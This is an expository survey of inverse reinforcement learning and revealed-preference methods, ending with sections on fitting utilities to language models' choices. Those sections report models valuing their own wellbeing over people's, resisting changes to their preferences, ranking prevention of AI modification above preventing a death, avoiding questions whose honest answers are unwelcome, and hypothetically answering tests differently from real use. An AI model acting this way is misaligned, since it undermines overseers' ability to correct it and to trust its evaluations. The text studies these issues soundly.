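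Ng and Russell formalized the problem in 2000, assuming that the observed policy is optimal. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, shows that this assumption gives a finite list of linear inequalities when the reward depends only on the state. From every state, following the observed policy must be worth at least as much as taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. As with Afriat's inequalities, there are usually many solutions, and a reward of zero everywhere is always one of them. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends estimating the whole set of solutions rather than just one.

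A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people take better actions more often, with probabilities like those in the multinomial logit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited data from such a person determine the reward up to two kinds of change.

One change to the reward, called potential shaping, never affects what the person does. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9, we can add 90 to the reward for entering a state and subtract 100 from the reward at the next step. When she enters the state, the later subtraction is discounted to 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the two changes cancel.

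The other change redistributes reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose a bus is on time half the time. Rewards of 10 for on time and 0 for late average 5, as do rewards of 5 and 5, and of 1,000 and −990. Her choice between the bus and walking depends only on the average.

Neither change matters if the analyst uses the inferred reward in the same environment with the same γ, because all compatible rewards then rank policies in the same order. But if the bus starts arriving on time 51% of the time, the three averages become 5.1, 5 and 24.9. If γ falls to 0.89, the loan brings in 90 and costs 89, so a loan a thousand times as large makes a profit of 1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that after almost any change in γ or the transition probabilities, however small, compatible rewards can differ as much as any two rewards can.

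Comparisons can identify more about rewards than demonstrations can. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of short action sequences determine the reward of every possible step, provided that the comparisons include single steps against no steps at all and people's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Small errors in the behavioral model

The results so far assume that the analyst has the right model of how the person acts. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each model is robust to.

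| Assumed model | Aim | Errors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Find the best policies | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Find the best policies | Any, if the best actions are always the most likely |
| Boltzmann-rational | Rank all policies | Only in how strongly she favors better actions |

In the second row, the person's exact probabilities don't matter, which is encouraging, but the analyst still has to model the environment correctly. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by how much someone could lose by acting on one when the other is true, with a maximum of 1. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

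Small changes in behavior can also have a large effect on the inferred preferences. If someone's rate of choosing A over B drops from 50.1% to 49.9%, she appears to prefer B instead of A. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof of this sensitivity uses only people who are nearly indifferent between everything, and such people may be rare. All these theorems cover the worst possible reward. In the bus and loan examples, the troublesome rewards contain large amounts that almost cancel out, so an analyst with good reason to exclude such rewards would be safer than the theorems imply.

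### How much data the set of rewards takes

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the set of all rewards that make an expert's behavior optimal. The rewards lie between −1 and 1. The estimate is within ε if every reward in the true set has a match in the estimated set that differs by at most ε in every state, action and time step, and vice versa. With S states, A actions and H time steps, the number of observations is of order

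H³SA (S + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. For 20 states, four actions, 12 steps, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 1%, this is about 340 million. The constants in the paper's proofs are far apart, and they put the worst-case requirement anywhere between about 85,000 and 28 billion.

The formula counts only the observations needed to learn where actions lead, because it assumes that the analyst already knows the expert's policy. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the analyst can learn the policy from one observation of each state-step pair, only 240 in total here. An analyst who also knows the environment, as in a board game, can then calculate the set directly.

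Restricting the possible rewards can make the estimate unstable. Suppose a commuter always takes the red bus, which is on time 51% of the time, over the blue bus, which is on time 50% of the time. If her reward depends only on whether she arrives on time, she must like being on time at least as much as being late. If the analyst estimates 49% for the red bus, the conclusion is reversed. The analyst would need about 6,800 rides to have a 95% chance of an estimate above 50%. Without the restriction, she might simply like the red bus, and the estimated set of rewards would change only gradually. Metelli and colleagues give a similar example, in which an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities moves the estimated set by at least 1.

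More observations of the same kind give a more accurate estimate of the set of rewards that fit the choices but don't shrink it, whereas data from several environments can. Suppose a commuter's choices show that the bus is worth 5 on average when it is on time half the time, and 8 when it is on time 80% of the time. Only rewards of 10 for being on time and 0 for being late fit both. This works only if the analyst has the right planner, since an anti-rational commuter with the opposite rewards would behave like this one in both environments.

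Watching less skilled people alongside the expert can also rule out some rewards, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that estimating the remaining set then takes more data.

### When the person has no complete ranking

An analyst can also wrongly assume that a person's preferences are complete. Suppose Nadia can't rank a teaching job near her parents against a research job abroad, and when forced to choose she picks each half the time. If the teaching salary rises by $500, she still can't rank the two, even though she almost always takes the higher salary when the job is the same. The jobs therefore aren't tied, since the raise would have broken a tie. The table shows what the Bradley–Terry model predicts after unlimited comparisons, with each pair equally common.

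| Choice | Observed | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching with raise over teaching | 99% | 81% |
| Teaching with raise over research | 50% | 68% |
| Research over teaching | 50% | 68% |

The fitted scores put the research job between the two teaching offers, but Nadia doesn't rank the jobs that way. More data would only make the analyst more confident in this ranking, as the fitted model approaches the closest match to her choice probabilities that one score per job allows.

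*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that a person who sometimes reverses her choices will look irrational to a machine that learns from them. The paper points out that developers usually force people to pick one of two answers when collecting comparisons for language models. Earlier work found that a machine has less reason to leave decisions to a person when it is too sure of what she wants and treats her as irrational.

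An analyst can allow for incomplete preferences by modeling a person with several utility functions. The person prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. For example, if Ines values each minute saved on her commute at between $5 and $10, she takes the closer apartment when the extra rent is less than $5 per minute saved and the cheaper one when it is more than $10. In between, she has no preference.

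This class has two unknowns instead of one, the two ends of the range in which Ines can't compare the options. If she can say that she can't compare them, an analyst who chooses the questions can find each end by binary search, which takes roughly twice as many answers in total. If she has to choose, the analyst must repeat questions to find where her choices become inconsistent, and then check whether a small improvement to one option settles her choice, as it would if she were merely indifferent.

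With three or more attributes, the sets of weights can take any shape. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, as it was for max–min expected utility, unless the analyst limits how many utility functions each person has.

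## Can choice data show what an AI system wants?

The same methods apply when the chooser is an AI system. Researchers ask a language model to choose between described outcomes, fit a utility to its answers, and check whether the utility predicts answers they left out of the fit. The answers are easy to collect, but it is harder to tell whether the fitted utility describes anything beyond answers to that kind of question.

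### The Utility Engineering experiments

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied 23 language models this way in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only a letter as the answer. Models sometimes favor one letter, so the team asked each question usually ten times in each order and pooled the answers.

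The first set of pairs was random, with every outcome appearing equally often. After each round of fitting, new pairs were added from outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. This method gave more accurate predictions than random pairs did for the same number of questions.

They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

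P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The outcome with the higher mean is always the predicted favorite. For predicting which outcome a model picks more often, the class is therefore just the class of rankings, with a VC dimension of 499.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. The fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models.

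Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their strongest preferences would flip. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models had developed value systems that nobody had designed.

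### How many answers do 500 outcomes take?

Five hundred outcomes make 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Giving each outcome a single score reduces the number needed to the order of 500 × ln 500, or about 3,100 comparisons, if the comparisons are well spread. With half that many comparisons chosen at random, one outcome on average would never appear.

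The scores would still be rough. If the outcomes are nearly tied, asking 3,100 questions once each leaves a typical error of about 0.8 in the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores, enough to make a 50% chance look like 69%. Asking each question 20 times takes 62,000 answers and reduces the error to about 0.18, if the answers are independent.

Collecting this much data is affordable. The experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 models and cost about $800. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models.

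But more answers to the same question help little if the choice depends on the situation. Suppose a model picks X over Y 50% of the time on average across situations, but its rate in any one situation typically differs from this average by 20 percentage points. An analyst who asks 20 times in one randomly chosen situation will typically miss the average by 22 points, and asking 2,000 times reduces this error only to 20 points. Asking four times in each of five randomly chosen situations reduces it to 14 points with only 20 answers.

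### How impressive is a good fit?

If a model class could fit most patterns of answers, its fit to the observed answers is only weak evidence for it. Suppose an AI system answered 3,100 randomly chosen questions by coin flip. Some ranking of the 500 outcomes would still match at least about 65% of its answers, but that ranking would match only about half of its answers to new questions. High accuracy on held-out choices therefore shows that the answers aren't random.

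Predictable choices and few cycles don't show that a model has a detailed ranking. Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into ten equal grades, from terrible to wonderful, and chooses at random between outcomes of the same grade. About 90% of random pairs come from different grades, so the grades alone would predict about 95% of its choices. Cycles can form only among three outcomes of the same grade, and random choices turn a quarter of those triples into cycles, so only about 0.24% of all triples would be cycles. The model would look highly coherent by both measures, but differences in fitted utility within a grade would be noise, because the model has no preference between those outcomes.

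One control is to measure accuracy separately on pairs of similar outcomes. Another is to predict a model's choices using utilities fitted to other models. If those utilities predict its choices nearly as well as its own fitted utilities do, the fit mostly reflects widely shared views about what is good and bad. This is plausible because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more than smaller models' do.

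A third control is to change the character that the model plays. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The same network can therefore produce very different utilities after a one-sentence change to the prompt, so a utility function that fits the choices well may describe only the character. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role.

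Researchers can also test AI models using consumer theory, for example by checking whether their purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these tests as useful because a model can fail them, but reports that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and what the choices are about.

### Favored letters and forced answers

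When forced to choose between two outcomes, some models pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this expresses indifference between the outcomes, rather than a lack of preferences. In both orders, GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but it always picked A when the sum was $3,000. Counting "always A" as a tie also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

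Wang and colleagues instead add a constant to the Bradley–Terry model for the advantage of one position. This can give a different strength of preference from pooling the two orders. Suppose that X scores 1 point more than Y and that being listed first is worth 2 points. The AI system then picks X 95% of the time when X comes first and 27% when it comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 61%, while the Bradley–Terry model with the constant recovers the 73% that a 1-point gap implies when position has no effect. Pooling still puts X ahead but understates the preference.

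In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to forcing a model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found, when the scale had four points and no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

Exchange rates can make a weak preference look strong. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of saving N lives rises with the logarithm of N. If saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.5 to the utility, and saving Japanese lives scores 0.5 more than saving the same number of American lives, then saving one Japanese life has the same utility as saving ten American lives. But if the utility of each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the model picks the Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives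 only 64% of the time. The ten-to-one rate depends as much on how little the utility rises with the number of lives as on the model's preference for saving Japanese lives.

The neutral answers aren't conclusive either, because developers may have trained GPT-4o to avoid ranking nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues had pointed out that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. A better test would keep the neutral option but offer a choice between 20 American lives and ten Japanese lives. A model that values all lives equally should choose the 20 American lives, while one that values a Japanese life as much as ten American lives should choose the ten Japanese lives.

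Forced answers can also distort data from people. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who have several priorities that can conflict. Their findings suggest that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the questions, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of a survey's answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. These results are compatible because a correlation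 across very different outcomes can stay high while many close comparisons change.

Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare outcomes, both with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In an experiment on 15 countries, changing the task significantly altered the choices of Llama 3.3 70B in 37% of comparisons between tasks. Rewording the questions did so in 10% of tests. Changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5%, the rate that chance alone would produce.

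They then fitted utilities to 50 outcomes. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI from being modified outranked preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but in none when there was no task. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this spread would arise by chance, because the ratio uses the largest and smallest of five estimates.

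The model might also have been predicting what a Reddit post would normally argue, without any change in its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart. Asking the model without giving it a task doesn't avoid the problem, because that setting gave some of the most unusual results.

A model may have preferences even if its choices depend on context, since people's choices do too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt emphasized pleasure as when it emphasized usefulness. Similar cues shift people's choices in the same direction.

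### Do stated choices match behavior?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

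| First entry | Second entry | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome at stake | Low-utility outcome at stake | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause at stake | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could vary the quality of their work, and they did worse work for a harmful cause, so they weren't simply ignoring the stakes. But a model might prefer an outcome and still do equally good work whatever the prize, as a conscientious person might. It might also treat the sponsor as fictional. The experiment shows that a coherent utility need not motivate better work, but it doesn't rule out the preferences having effects elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice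 and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

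As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger and less cyclic preferences, which suggests that this pattern isn't limited to hypothetical outcomes. But a model may not give up anything by doing a task. The models' favorite questions were ones the researchers had written to elicit the kind of text the models produced when free to write anything. The models may choose these questions because of a stable tendency to produce such text, which isn't necessarily a desire.

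These experiments also bear on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose, so they can avoid asking whether models feel anything. They note that Anthropic has reported similar tests of its Claude models, but that those tests covered only five features of tasks, such as difficulty and urgency. According to Trhlik and colleagues, one of these reports found that the choices changed substantially depending on who asked and how. Anyone who wants to respect a model's preferences would then have to decide which of its choices to count.

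A model's choices in context can also differ from its self-reports. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios, such as controlling a runaway trolley, are still hypothetical.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models simplified medical cases. For each case, a model estimated the probability of a disease and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The analyst needs both answers to infer how the model weighs missed diseases against false alarms. If missing a disease is c times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, diagnosing is better when the probability is above 1/(1 + c). A model that reports 25% and diagnoses the disease therefore acts as if c is at least 3.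 If it actually believed the probability was 50%, the same diagnosis would imply only that c is at least 1.

The table shows how often each model made the best decision given its estimated probability and a set of costs. In the last column, the prompt also supplied the true probability.

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
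| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The inferred costs have an advantage in matching the decisions because they were fitted to them. In some settings, the models also deferred almost every time unless the prompt included a probability. A near-zero cost for deferring would match those decisions but wouldn't show how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. Including the probability made the decisions more consistent but also changed the inferred costs.

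Preferences that a language model shows in questionnaires may not carry over to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard questionnaires than in strategic games.

### Systems that recognize a test

The guarantees of learning theory assume that later questions resemble the sampled ones. A system that recognizes tests and answers them differently from other questions breaks this assumption. Suppose a system picks X over Y 90% of the time when it recognizes a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 95% of test questions, the analyst will see it pick X 86.5% of the time and have little reason for suspicion. If it recognizes all of them, its test answers contain no information about what it does in real use, however many the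 analyst collects.

A question with two labeled outcomes and a one-letter answer may be easy to recognize as a test because it doesn't look much like ordinary use. Trhlik and colleagues' results show that answers to the bare question can be a poor guide to answers given during a task, though they don't show that models recognized a test. To reduce the risk of being misled, an analyst can record choices that arise in ordinary work, such as which of two assigned tasks an agent starts first, and compare them with the test answers. Making models perform the chosen task, as Wang and colleagues did, brings the test closer to ordinary work, but an explicit request to choose could still look like a test.

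### Stable dispositions or answers to one format?

Fitted utilities may describe stable dispositions, which would explain why they predict new choices, why their broad order holds across translation and changes of task, and why models also show coherent preferences when they have to perform the tasks they choose. The utilities may instead summarize responses to one format, which would explain why GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared when it could give a neutral answer, and why preferred outcomes didn't lead to better work. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the apparent consistency of models' values depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

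Each reading may be right about different parts of the same utility function. A model could reliably prefer curing a disease to receiving a kayak, while its ranking of lives in two countries depends on the prompt. Even if the model chose consistently across prompts, an analyst could infer what it wants only by assuming how its preferences lead to its choices.

An analyst could compare the two readings by fitting utilities to a model's forced choices and using them to predict its choices during real tasks. Suppose these utilities predict 83% of the real-task choices correctly, compared with 80% for the average utilities of other models and 94% for utilities fitted to the model's own real-task choices. The forced choices would then capture 3 of the 14 percentage points specific to that model, or about a fifth. A share near 100% would favor the first reading, and a share near zero would favor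 the second.
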